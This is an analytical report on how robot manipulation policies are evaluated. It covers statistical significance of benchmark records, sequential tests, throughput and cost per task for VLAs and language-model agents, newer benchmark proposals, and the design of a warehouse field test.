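Simulated benchmarks ought to do better, since extra rollouts take only computer time. Jiang and colleagues checked whether claimed records on five of them improved on earlier results by more than chance would explain. This is hard to check because most papers publish only a total. Suppose two policies attempt the same 500 starting states, and the older one succeeds in 475 (95%) and the newer one in 485 (97%). Only the starting states where one succeeds and the other fails give evidence about which is better. The totals could come from ten such states, all successes for the newer policy, which would be strong evidence, or from 40, with the newer policy succeeding in 25 and the older in 15, which would be much weaker.

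A reader who has only the totals cannot tell these cases apart. Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out the most and least favourable arrangements that fit each pair of totals. They called a gain provably significant only if it would pass a statistical test at the 5% level even under the least favourable one. Applied to one LIBERO suite of 500 rollouts, this rule makes records harder to prove as the scores rise:

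| Previous best | Lowest new score that is provably better |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97.2% |
| 98% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 100% |

LIBERO is close to saturation, the point where top scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates policies. Once one policy scores 99%, total scores alone can prove another policy better only if it scores 100%.

Only 19.8% of the claims of a record score on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv were provably significant, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Jiang and colleagues note that part of this difference is because RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have few results, so their scores are further apart and the gaps are easier to prove.

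Many of the four in five LIBERO records that fail are inconclusive rather than false, and some would probably pass if their developers released the result of every rollout. But a half-point lead gives a buyer almost no evidence of which policy is better, even on LIBERO.

### A larger study

The Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful test when it compared a pretrained model with policies trained from scratch. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses 50 real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and condition, 1,800 in total, and 200 per combination in simulation.

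The people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing. For each starting arrangement, they ran every policy once in random order, putting the objects back each time with the same kind of image overlay that RoboDojo uses. Any change in the light during the day therefore affected all the policies about equally. This matters because running more trials does not remove a systematic difference in test conditions. In PhAIL, moving a camera and a tote to opposite sides of the workspace lowered one policy's completion rate from 57.8% to 35.6%. A tester who ran one policy before such a change and another after it would have confused the effect of the layout with a difference between the policies.

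Even with these precautions, many differences were too small to detect. After further training on each task, the pretrained model was significantly better than the policy trained from scratch on only three of 16 simulated tasks it had already seen, with 200 rollouts of each policy. When the Toyota team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, that number rose to ten. Pooling the tasks made the advantage clear. The team concludes that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because they usually run too few trials to distinguish small effects from chance.

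The study's results come from one training run per policy, so they don't show how much a second run would have differed. The team also chose tasks on which they expected success rates of around 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to see there. That is sensible for a comparison, but it doesn't show whether a policy is reliable enough for a factory. Even 50 successes in 50 trials would show only that a policy succeeds more than 94% of the time.

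Scoring errors also limit what trials can show. Other people checked about a quarter of the rollouts for the team and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. This hardly affects a comparison between policies that succeed half the time, but 2.3% is 23 times the failure rate that a 99.9% success threshold allows. Verifying such a threshold requires a more accurate method than having a person fill in a form, such as using a sensor in the fixture to detect whether the part is in place.

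### Stopping a test early

Suppose a tester runs 20 trials of two policies, finds no clear winner, then runs ten more and tests again. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) explains why this invalidates an ordinary statistical test. The test's 5% error rate holds only for one look at a number of trials fixed in advance. Every further look is another chance for luck to produce a difference. With ten evenly spaced looks and large samples, two equally good policies would appear significantly different about 19% of the time.

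Sequential tests allow repeated checks of the results by requiring stronger evidence at each one. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate beforehand. After each pair of trials, the tester applies a rule to the successes so far to decide whether to declare a winner or continue. The rule spreads the permitted error over all the checks. If one policy is much better, the test ends quickly. If the two are close, it may reach the maximum without enough evidence to declare a winner. STEP, a rule designed by Snyder and colleagues, needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, and the reduction is largest when the policies are hard to tell apart. The Toyota team also used a sequential test for its success rates.

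A plant could test a single robot in the same way, using the sequential probability ratio test, a classic method that compares two hypotheses as results come in. Suppose the buyer wants to accept a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time and reject one that succeeds 99% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. The robot's score starts at zero, rises by 0.009 with each successful cycle and falls by 2.3 with each failure. The buyer accepts the robot when the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it when the score falls to −2.94.

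A robot that never fails passes after about 325 cycles. One failure adds roughly 250 cycles, and a robot that fails twice in the first 185 or so is rejected. The test needs far fewer than the 3,000 failure-free cycles required by the rule of three because passing shows only that a robot is very unlikely to be as bad as 99%. Its success rate could still be 99.7%.

Each of these trial counts applies to only one version of the robot, and some systems, such as Amazon's Robin, are retrained every few days. At BMW's rate of 428 cycles a shift, 3,000 cycles take seven shifts, so a policy updated weekly would be replaced before anyone could show that it reached 99.9% reliability.

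## Speed, throughput and cost per task

A test that records only success or failure leaves out how long the robot took. At a picking station, a threefold difference in speed usually matters more than a difference of a few percentage points in success rate.

### Success within a time limit

Every success rate depends on a time limit, and the limits are usually generous. PhAIL, the benchmark for picking with a real arm, allows 30 seconds per item. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, the post that launched it in March 2026, a person using bare hands moves the same items at 1,331 an hour, or one every 2.7 seconds. A policy that successfully moved every item in 29 seconds would score 100% but move 124 items an hour, about 9% of the person's pace.

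Simulated benchmarks can be even more lenient about speed. LIBERO limits the number of robot motion steps in each attempt, and the simulator normally waits while the policy computes its next move. A policy that needed ten minutes of computing between movements could still get a perfect score.

The choice of time limit can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose policy A completes 98% of its picks and takes 25 seconds per pick, while policy B completes 85% and takes 8 seconds, and that failed picks take as long as successful ones.

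| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a 30-second limit | 98% | 85% |
| Success rate with a 20-second limit | 0% | 85% |
| Units per hour if failures need no clearing | 141 | 383 |
| Units per hour if each failure takes one minute to clear | 135 | 180 |
| Units per hour if each failure takes five minutes to clear | 114 | 58 |

Under the usual kind of limit, A has the higher success rate, but B moves more items if clearing a failure takes less than about 100 seconds. The success rates alone are not enough to work this out.

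### The time-to-success curve

Arkhangelskiy designed PhAIL to retain timing data. He founded Positronic Robotics, which sells tools for developing robot policies. The company's *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026) argues that success rates do not translate directly into deployment decisions, and that managers need to know units per hour and the mean time between failures or assists (MTBF/A).

A single arm with a two-fingered gripper moves items one at a time from one tote to another. Each run uses one kind of item, either wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries. Four policies learned from the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of recordings. Three of them ($\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA) are pretrained VLAs, and the fourth, ACT, was trained from scratch. Software chose the next policy at random. The operator did not know which policy was running and stepped in only to stop unsafe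 movements. For comparison, people did the same task by controlling the arm remotely in 396 of the roughly 995 runs.

For each item, Arkhangelskiy measures the time $T$ from the previous successful placement, or from the start of the run for the first item. The time-to-success curve gives the share of items placed within $t$ seconds:

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

Some items never arrive because the robot throws them off the table, drops them and leaves them there, or has to be stopped for safety. PhAIL counts these hard failures as taking infinite time. If 5% of picks end this way, the curve levels off at 95% however long the test lasts, so the level it reaches shows reliability and its steepness shows speed.

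If time runs out while the robot is still working on an item, we know only that the item would have taken longer. PhAIL handles these items with the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Suppose the robot starts ten picks and four succeed within 20 seconds. Two of the other six are then cut off because their runs end, and one of the remaining four succeeds at 40 seconds. After 20 seconds, 60% of picks were unfinished, and a quarter of those still under observation then finished, which leaves 45% unfinished and gives an estimated success rate of 55% within 40 seconds. Counting the two interrupted picks as failures would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 63%. The method assumes that interrupted picks would have gone on like the others, so its estimate is too high if the robot was stuck.

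The usual measures all come from this curve. The success rate with a limit of $\tau$ seconds is its height at that point, $F(\tau)$. Average time per item is the area above the curve up to the limit:

$$\bar{T}_\tau = \int_0^{\tau} \big(1 - F(t)\big)\,dt$$

An item that has not arrived by the limit counts as $\tau$ seconds. PhAIL uses 240 seconds for this average, so each dropped item costs the policy four minutes, not far from the five minutes of clearing time assumed for the robots in earlier examples. Units per hour is 3,600 divided by the average time per item. The remaining measure is

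$$\text{MTBF/A} = \frac{\bar{T}_\tau}{1 - F(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is now the time limit of a run. If the robot spends an average of 60 seconds on each item and a quarter of items never arrive, it fails once every 240 seconds.

### What PhAIL found

| | Average time per item | Throughput compared with remote control | Items placed within 30 seconds | Chance of placing an item faster than the remote operator |
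|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the arm | 10.5 s | 100% | | |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 47% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 51% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | | 2.7% |

The best policies took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same arm. They fell furthest behind on the slowest picks, so a video of a typical pick would make them look faster than they are.

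SmolVLA was clearly the worst, but the order of the other three depends on the measure. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds and had the shortest average time, by half a second. $\pi_{0.5}$ had the highest throughput, which Arkhangelskiy calculates separately for each kind of object and then averages. ACT had the highest chance of beating the remote operator.

The difference between $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T is small enough to be chance, but ACT's result has a real cause. ACT places more items than the other two within the first few seconds, so its curve starts higher, but the other curves later overtake it. PhAIL's statistical test can detect this kind of difference because it uses the largest vertical gap between two curves. ACT also dropped 5.7% of items outside the workspace, compared with 4.2% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 3.5% for GR00T. The remote operator usually finished an item in about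 ten seconds, so a comparison with the operator counts only ACT's fast start. A warehouse also pays for the slow picks, so average time is a better measure for it.

The layout of the station also affects which policy completes more items. With the outside camera and a tote on the same side, GR00T completed 57.8% of items and $\pi_{0.5}$ 51.1%. With them on opposite sides, where one tote partly hid the other from view, GR00T fell to 35.6% and $\pi_{0.5}$ to 45.0%. A buyer who tested only one layout could have chosen the wrong policy for the other.

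Throughput also varied with the object. At launch, the policies averaged 71 wooden spoons an hour but only 32 pairs of scissors and 35 batteries. The developers had recorded about twice as much training data with spoons as with scissors or batteries, and they report a correlation of 0.96 between hours of data and throughput. The correlation covers only four kinds of object, so it may just mean that spoons are easy to grip.

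### Five percent or fourteen percent

The launch post in March put the best policy at 5% of human throughput, while the paper in May put it at about 14%. Most of the difference comes from which human the policy is compared with.

| | Units per hour at launch | Best policy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Person using bare hands | 1,331 | 5% |
| Person steering the arm | 330 | 19% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 64 | 100% |

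The 5% is measured against bare hands, and the paper's 14% is measured against remote control. The launch figures would give 19% relative to remote control. The paper's figure is probably lower because the paper adds four minutes for each lost item, weights the four objects equally and uses newer runs.

A person takes four times as long when operating the arm remotely as when working by hand, and the policy takes five times as long as the remote operator. A policy that matched the operators would still reach only a quarter of manual speed. Policies might eventually become faster than the operators, who work through a control device with little sense of touch, but faster hardware would also help.

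The launch post also reported an MTBF/A of 4.0 minutes for $\pi_{0.5}$, 3.9 for GR00T, 3.6 for ACT and 2.7 for SmolVLA, and concluded that the best model needs an operator every four minutes. Four minutes is also the time limit for a typical eight-item run. Between 64% and 89% of runs ended because time ran out, and the paper's formula counts any item unfinished at the limit as a failure, so a policy that rarely finishes a run can hardly score much above four minutes. Arkhangelskiy also found that a longer limit raises MTBF/A and lowers units per hour.

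Operators stopped $\pi_{0.5}$ for safety in 4.2% of runs. A typical run lasts at most four minutes, so that is at least one stop about every hour and a half. At its pace, it would also drop about three items an hour outside the workspace. Counting only these stops and drops, someone would have to help it about every 17 minutes. The true interval is probably between 4 and 17 minutes, depending on how many of the unfinished runs would have succeeded, so someone would have to stay at the station.

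Positronic Robotics invited other developers to submit policies and planned to add more robots from the second quarter of 2026. In March, its home page, *We measure how physical AI actually performs*, listed NVIDIA's DreamZero among the models, but neither the launch table nor the May paper gives a result for it. In August, Arkhangelskiy's leaderboard still listed four models and one task. These results therefore predate the language-model agents that overtook VLAs on other benchmarks in the autumn.

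### Minutes and dollars per task for language-model agents

Language-model agents have higher success rates than most VLAs, but they are slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, where the best agent finished one in ten, Playground reports that each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model usage.

These figures include failed attempts. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $S$, a completed task costs $c/S$ on average. At a 10% success rate, $115 per completed task means about $11.50 and three minutes per attempt. Playground projects that a completed task will take about $12 and three minutes within a year if the pace since September holds. On the slower trend of the past two years, both figures would fall about 2.5-fold, to roughly $46 and 12 minutes. In both projections, the entire reduction comes from a higher success rate, while the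 cost and duration of an attempt stay the same. Once an agent nearly always succeeds, the cost per task can fall further only if each attempt becomes cheaper.

*单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) describes Astranomy, an NVIDIA study from October that tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab. The best agent set-up succeeded in 74.8% of rollouts, 23.8 points ahead of the best specialised robot model. Each success used 30.9 million tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) and cost about $36.40. When the researchers called the same model directly, with no memory between calls, it succeeded in 66.3% of rollouts at $1.96 per task. The last 8.5 points of success rate made each task almost 19 times as expensive. Where a failed attempt does no harm, retrying with the cheaper method would often be better.

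Costs on real robots are in the same range. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot directly. On the harder of two object-selection tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time at about $5 per attempt, while conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time. The team had to adjust the system to handle the model's delays. For simple tasks, *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports $0.94 per run for GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1, though both failed at precision work.

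A worker paid $25 an hour gives a sense of scale.

| Test | Model cost | Working time the same money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, per completed task | $115 | 4.6 hours |
| RoboLab, best agent set-up, per success | $36.40 | 87 minutes |
| Toloka's two-armed robot, per attempt | $5 | 12 minutes |
| RoboLab, direct calls, per task | $1.96 | 5 minutes |
| Simple tasks, per run | $0.94 | 2 minutes |

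Most picking and loading jobs take a person a few seconds, so even the cheapest entry in the table is far too expensive for such work. The costs also exclude the robot. The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend over time, but it does show that the same model can cost $2 or $36 depending on how people use it.

Much of the task time goes into deciding what to do. 华尔街见闻 reports that an agent in one RoboColiseum test took 32.5 minutes and made 16.7 planning decisions per task, about one every two minutes. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, it needed 58 minutes and 35.6 decisions.

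Artificial Analysis ranks models in its humanoid test only by success and partial progress, not by time or cost. GPT-6.2 Astra led in November with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at a task close to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought in, but with so few attempts its true success rate could be as low as 74%. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished the laundry task.

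An agent could also use the model only to develop a control program, which the robot would then run without it. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes the ACE-CaP-0 project, in which Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot. The programs then ran without the model and succeeded in 92.1% of real trials. If developing a program cost $500 (an invented figure), the model would add 50 cents to the cost of each cycle over 1,000 cycles, or half a cent over 100,000. The robot would also no longer have to wait for the model. This is close to how engineers already program industrial arms, except that a model writes the program. If the approach became reliable, it would remove most speed and price objections to using language models in a factory.

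### Whether speed matters

Rivière and Denain write that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for being slower at each task. They consider transfer to new objects and places a bigger obstacle to deployment than speed.

A robot that works 20 hours a day runs 2.5 times as long as a worker on an eight-hour shift, so the longer day fully compensates only if the robot is no more than 2.5 times slower. A robot three times slower produces 83% of a worker's daily output, and one ten times slower produces 25%. Amazon's stowing robots, which handle 224 units an hour against 243 for people, would do 2.3 shifts' worth of work in 20 hours. Longer hours are therefore a strong argument for robots that are already nearly as fast as people.

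A slow robot might still pay if it is cheap. At the earlier prices of $10 an hour for the robot and $25 for the worker, 20 hours of robot time costs $200, the same as eight hours of labour. A robot that never needs help therefore breaks even if it takes 2.5 times as long as the worker. If it instead cost a flat $100 a day and ran 20 hours a day, it could take five times as long.

Running a robot for extra hours is of little use on an assembly line, because no work arrives at night. Suppose a car comes past every 84 seconds and a worker needs 60 seconds for the job. A robot that takes four times as long needs 240 seconds, so the plant would need three robots side by side, each with its own supply of parts. A single welding fixture like the one at BMW has no room for them. A language-model agent that takes two minutes over each decision would still be making its first decision when the next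 car arrived.

Preparing parts in advance loosens the constraint a little. The robots that now fill trolleys at BMW's Spartanburg plant can work ahead of the line. If the line runs 16 hours a day and the robot 20, the robot can take 25% longer to fill a trolley than the line takes to use one, but the plant needs space to store the extra trolleys. That is much less slack than three to ten times. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports that Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said in August that these robots are still slower than people. In the same article, Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" and argues that simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

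Even when a job can run overnight with no set pace, a robot 20 times slower than a person can cost far more. Suppose a warehouse lets $\pi_{0.5}$ pick for 20 hours at the speed it reached in PhAIL. It would move 1,280 items at a cost of $200. A person working by hand at the test pace could move them in 58 minutes for $24 in wages. A person could not keep up that pace all day, but even at half the speed would finish in about two hours. The robot would also drop about 60 items outside the workspace, with nobody there to pick them up.

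Loading the lathe overnight is a much better case for Rivière and Denain, because the machine sets most of the pace and would otherwise stand idle. With 180 seconds of cutting and a 20-second exchange, the lathe can make 216 parts in 12 hours. It still makes 180 if the robot takes three times as long over the exchange, and 113 if the robot takes ten times as long.

But nobody is there to clear a failure, so the first one ends the night. If each cycle fails with probability $f$ and there is time for $n$ cycles, the expected number of good parts is

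$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-f)^k = \frac{(1-f)\big(1-(1-f)^n\big)}{f}$$

| Exchange time | Cycles that fail | Parts possible in 12 hours | Parts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1% | 216 | 88 |
| 60 seconds | 0.1% | 180 | 165 |
| 200 seconds | 0.1% | 113 | 107 |

The robot that is ten times slower still makes more parts than the fast one because it fails a tenth as often. Speed is a minor issue for this job compared with reliability, which is the obstacle. A program that succeeded in 92.1% of cycles, as Claude Opus 5.5's programs did, would stop on average after about a dozen parts, less than an hour into the night.

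## What better evaluation would look like

None of the benchmarks described so far measures speed, human help, defects and rare objects in the same run. PhAIL comes closest because it times every item, but it covers one arm and four kinds of object. Several newer proposals each fix part of the problem.

### Kits, codes and central judges

Chen and colleagues designed ManipulationNet to let outsiders check how a team ran the test. It sends the same kits to every laboratory, and each registered team points a separate camera at the robot. When the team starts an official attempt, its computer registers the attempt with a central server, which returns a random code. The team writes this code on paper and keeps it in view of the camera, so it can't submit an old video. At random moments the server also requests a hash of the current video frame, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single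 byte. Judges later check the uploaded video against these hashes. According to NIST's *Spotlight* (2026), AI software gives the first score and experts, including two NIST researchers, double-check it.

Most of the physical tasks come from assembly work. In one, the robot inserts steel pegs of five shapes into holes with clearances of 3, 1, 0.1 or 0.02 mm. The board is transparent, which makes it hard for cameras to see. A factory can use results for each clearance more easily than a single success rate, because a plant that needs 0.1 mm fits can look up those results directly.

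ManipulationNet also records human help, which most papers leave out. ManipulationNet's *General* describes three levels of autonomy, from remote control to no human help. Where the rules allow help, the team sends a signal for each single command, or one at the start and another at the end of longer help. The log therefore shows how often people helped and for how long.

The main loophole is that teams can discard a performance they are unhappy with before uploading it, according to ManipulationNet's *Submission*. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance with each of the 20 holes. It will fill ten on average, but a team that runs it five times and uploads the best attempt will usually report 12 or 13. A weekly limit on attempts slows this but doesn't prevent it. The server already registers each attempt at the start, so the organisers could close the loophole by publishing the number of discarded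 attempts.

It is too early to say whether the scores predict performance in deployment. The published baselines are preliminary, and each comes from a method built only for the task it was tested on. The attempts are also as short as those in other benchmarks.

### Fixing the range of scenes instead of the scenes

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing only the rules for generating test scenes. Its example uses an IKEA shelf unit with 12 compartments. A program leaves six of them empty and fills the others with doors and drawers chosen at random from up to 82 inserts. A number called a seed determines the whole arrangement, so any laboratory can rebuild it. Testers draw new seeds for each test, so teams have to prepare for the whole range of arrangements instead of practising on fixed ones,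 as they can with a public kit or LIBERO's stored starting states.

The price is that some scenes are harder than others, so luck in the draw affects the score. If a robot attempts each task $J$ times in each of $K$ scenes, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scene}} + B/J}{K}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{scene}}$ is the standard deviation of the robot's true success rate from scene to scene, and $B$ measures the chance variation between attempts in the same scene. More attempts per scene shrink only the second term. If success rates vary by 20 points between scenes, a test with six scenes has a standard error of at least 8 points, however often the robot repeats each task.

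Gläßer and colleagues tested two robots, a Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm and a Hello Robot Stretch 3, in two countries. In 568 trials, Spot opened 71% of doors and 88% of drawers, while Stretch opened 18% and 64%. With so few scenes, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 33 percentage points for doors and 23 for drawers. Spot's lead exceeded both thresholds, though only narrowly for drawers. Results from small subsets of scenes could reverse the order, with Spot opening 65% of drawers in one subset and Stretch opening 71% in another.

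Testing both robots in some of the same scenes helps, because the difficulty of a shared scene affects both. With half the scenes shared, the detectable differences would fall to 26 and 18 points. But detecting a 5-point difference on drawers, with different scenes for each robot, would take about 21 times as many scenes. One person needed three days for Spot's 150 trials, so at that pace Spot's trials alone would take nearly eight weeks of work.

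The same researcher rebuilt the shared scenes in both laboratories, so the study doesn't show how much two independent teams' results would differ. The study also relies on honest reporting, and the testers reset the task between attempts. For a buyer, the bigger limitation is that no warehouse resembles a random selection of IKEA inserts, but the method would work just as well with a warehouse's own orders.

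### Conveyors, time windows and tight fits

*LIBERO-Industry* uses LIBERO's simulator but replaces its tasks with industrial ones. The robot takes parts from a moving conveyor and puts them in a fixture, loads them from a plate into slots that move and stop, or moves them from one moving line to another. The 216 tasks vary in part, speed, direction and fit. At the easiest level, the robot can drop a part anywhere in a broad tray, and at the hardest, it has to put the part into an inlay cut to its shape. The conveyor's schedule sets the time limit, so a slow policy fails.

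Five policies trained on standard LIBERO each attempted 360 rollouts on conveyor tasks, and none succeeded once. This shows that skill on LIBERO's household tasks doesn't carry over to a conveyor, but the policies had never practised on one. Like a saturated benchmark, where every policy scores near the top, a test on which every policy scores zero can't rank them. One partial score, the share of parts in their proper places at the end, was 11% to 13%. However, 12.3% of the parts were already in place at the start, so a robot that never moved would have scored about the same.

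A separate test of $\pi_{0.5}$ is more informative because it added the difficulties one after another. Success fell from 97.0% at the start to 43.8% after four changes, to 2.1% when the robot had to handle several parts, and then to zero. Some of the drop below 43.8% is expected when steps are chained, since a policy that handles one part 43.8% of the time would handle three in a row only about 8% of the time. Each stage kept all the earlier changes, so the test doesn't show how much each change lowers success by itself.

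The researchers also checked their simulator against a real arm. They trained two versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same 95 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones from LIBERO to one and from LIBERO-Industry to the other. On a conveyor moving at 5 cm a second, the version trained with LIBERO-Industry placed 17 of 72 parts and the other placed three. At 3 cm a second they placed 25 and 19, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on the simulated conveyor therefore seems to help on a real one, though a robot that places a quarter of its parts is far from meeting any factory's needs. The test still ends after a few parts, and the researchers leave recovery from failures and long-run throughput to future work.

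### A card that shows what nobody measured

Changing what papers report would take much less work than building a new benchmark. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a preprint from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, Ando proposes that every robotics paper include a "deployment-evidence card". The card would state the robot, the site, the length of the test, the number and type of interventions, the setup and calibration effort, the slowest response times, the energy used, the safety monitor, what the robot does when it fails, and the conditions it can't handle. Authors who didn't measure something would have to write "not measured". A card for Figure AI's trial at BMW would have had entries for hours, parts and the most common hardware failure, but blanks for interventions and placement accuracy.

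Ando also argues against averaging the entries into one score, since a high success rate could then hide a missing safety check. Some entries should work as gates. If $s_g$ is the evidence for a critical item such as safety, security or testing after software updates, and $\theta_g$ the minimum for it, one way to write the rule is

$$\Psi = \prod_{g} I(s_g \ge \theta_g)\ \times\ \sum_j w_j s_j$$

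where $I$ is 1 if the item meets its minimum and 0 if not, and the sum is a weighted average of the less critical items. A robot with excellent task results but no evidence that it still works after an update scores zero.

The proposal has no data behind it yet. Ando sets no minimum values and acknowledges that nobody has shown on a large scale that the cards predict anything. But the suggested check is a good one. Collect a robot's evidence score $s$ at the start of a pilot, count the interventions that follow, and fit

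$$E[\text{interventions}] = \text{hours} \times e^{a + b s}$$

If $b$ is not clearly below zero, the score doesn't predict how much help the robot will need. The same check would work with a LIBERO score or a RoboArena rating in place of $s$, and the field lacks this kind of direct test of its benchmarks.

### A test for one picking station

A warehouse could combine these proposals into one test. For the picking robot that makes 540 attempts an hour, the test would last ten working days, with two eight-hour shifts a day at one station. Each day the robot would work one shift and a person the other, using the same totes, scanner and order software. The manager would randomly assign the robot to five morning shifts and five evening shifts.

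Amazon compared its stowing software by assigning single pods at random, which gives many more comparisons than assigning whole shifts. Whole shifts are better here because otherwise the robot and the person would have to deal with messes the other left in a tote. However, this gives only ten pairs. If the difference in output between robot and person varied by 30 units an hour from day to day, the test would measure the average difference to within about 21 units an hour.

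Most test items come from customers' orders as they arrive, so popular products appear as often as people buy them. Before the supplier sets up the robot, the warehouse also chooses 2,000 products at random and keeps them and their photos away from the supplier. During the test, the order software sends enough of these to the station to make up 10% of the robot's 43,200 attempts, or roughly two attempts per product. The test uses many products for the same reason that Gläßer and colleagues give for using many scenes. If success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points across products, testing 50 products would leave a standard error of at least 2.8 points, while testing 2,000 would reduce the part due to product variation to 0.4.

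The warehouse reports success rates for known and new products separately so that it can weight them by the share of new products it expects. If the robot succeeds on 95% of picks for known products and 85% for new ones, its overall success rate would be 94.7% in a week when 3% of picks are for new products, and 93.5% when a Christmas range raises that share to 15%.

During the test, nobody resets anything between cycles, so each one starts from whatever the last one left. The robot's morning start-up counts as part of the shift. Only the staff who would normally be on the floor may help, and the supplier may not change the software. Everyone who helps, including remote operators, presses a button when they start and when they finish.

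The log records each attempt as a success, an unproductive cycle or a defect, and counts the requests that the robot declines. The robot's own sensors will miss some defects, but a scale under the customer's container and the packers downstream can catch some of those. People who don't work for the supplier also watch a random sample of the picks that nobody flagged. Watching 6,000 picks at six seconds each takes ten hours. If they find no defects, the defect rate among unflagged picks is probably below one in 2,000.

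**Length.** The number of picks needed depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the supplier promises at most one defect in 400 attempts, and the warehouse wants to rule out a rate of one in 200. It can run 3,900 attempts and accept up to 12 defects. A robot that just meets the promise will pass about 80% of the time, and one with a defect rate of one in 200 will pass only 5% of the time. The test takes just over seven hours, so a single shift is enough to check the defect rate if defects don't cluster.

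Measuring the damage rate takes longer because damage is rarer. If the robot damaged three or fewer items over all ten robot shifts, that would show that it damages fewer than one in 5,000. A robot that damages one in 20,000 would pass this test about 83% of the time.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for the person and for declined requests.

| Per hour | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
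| Attempts | 540 | 405 |
| Successes | 510 | 400 |
| Unproductive cycles | 27 | 4 |
| Defects | 3 | 1 |
| Requests declined | 20 | 0 |
| Help from other staff | 4 times, 6 minutes in all | None |

This robot would almost certainly fail to meet the supplier's promise, since it would cause about 22 defects in 3,900 attempts, but the warehouse might still want it. A person would need about 76 minutes to pick the 510 items the robot picks in an hour. The robot needs six minutes of help in that hour, and clearing up its defects, at two minutes each, takes another six. After allowing for the person's own defects, the robot saves about 67 minutes of work an hour. With the worker at $25 an hour and the robot at $10, the net saving is about $18 an hour. The robot also causes 1.7 more defects an hour than a person would picking the same items, so it pays for itself if each extra defect costs the warehouse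 less than about $10 on top of the clearing up.

### What simulation is still good for

A warehouse can't run a ten-day test on every policy, but it can use a simulator to screen out weak ones if the simulator's ranking is roughly right. Yang and colleagues, in their NVIDIA proposal for simulated evaluation, suggest estimating the chance that a policy's real success rate passes a threshold, given its simulated one. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate policies are good enough for the station, and the simulated test passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the others. The test would pass 42 policies, 18 of them good. The warehouse would wrongly reject two good policies, but it would have 42 left to test instead of 100, and each would have a 43% chance of being good enough instead of 20%.

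These percentages are invented. Estimating the real ones requires policies tested both in simulation and in the field, and very few exist. Yang and colleagues left the measurement to future experiments.

Simulation is better established as a way to find what a policy is sensitive to. An engineer who knows from the LIBERO-RIG tests that X-VLA depends on its camera staying in place can build a stiffer camera mount before the robot arrives, even if the exact percentages are wrong. Yang and colleagues also want simulators to sort failures by type, such as a missed grasp, a dropped object, a position out of reach or a wrong decision. A developer can learn more from this than from a success rate.

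Simulators are also useful for testing rare failures. If one pick in 5,000 involves a torn bag, one reaches the station about every nine hours, and the ten robot shifts would include only eight or nine. In a simulator, the robot can try 1,000. If it drops 40% of them, torn bags add 0.008 percentage points to the defect rate. The drop rate comes from the simulator, but the frequency of torn bags has to come from the site's records. The simulator also has to model a torn bag well, which is hard. NIST lists physical test methods and guidance for validating physics simulators among its projects on grasping.

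### Objections to field tests

A field test costs less per attempt than a laboratory test. An observer for all 20 shifts would cost $4,000 at the same wage, and paying two reviewers to each watch ten hours of video would cost another $500. For that the warehouse gets 43,200 robot attempts, while the OpenVLA team spent more than 100 hours on about 2,500. The robot also does useful work during the test. The main expense is buying or renting the robot and fitting it into the building beforehand. The test is therefore cheap for a warehouse that already has a pilot but impossible for most university groups, though they can still fill in a card.

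Another objection is that the result reflects the whole system, so if one supplier's robot beats another's, nobody can tell whether the policy, the gripper or the feeding of totes made the difference. Gläßer and colleagues' comparison has this problem too, since Spot and Stretch differ in both hardware and software. This doesn't matter to a buyer, who is buying the whole system, but a leaderboard on identical arms, such as RoboArena, remains the better tool for researchers comparing policies.

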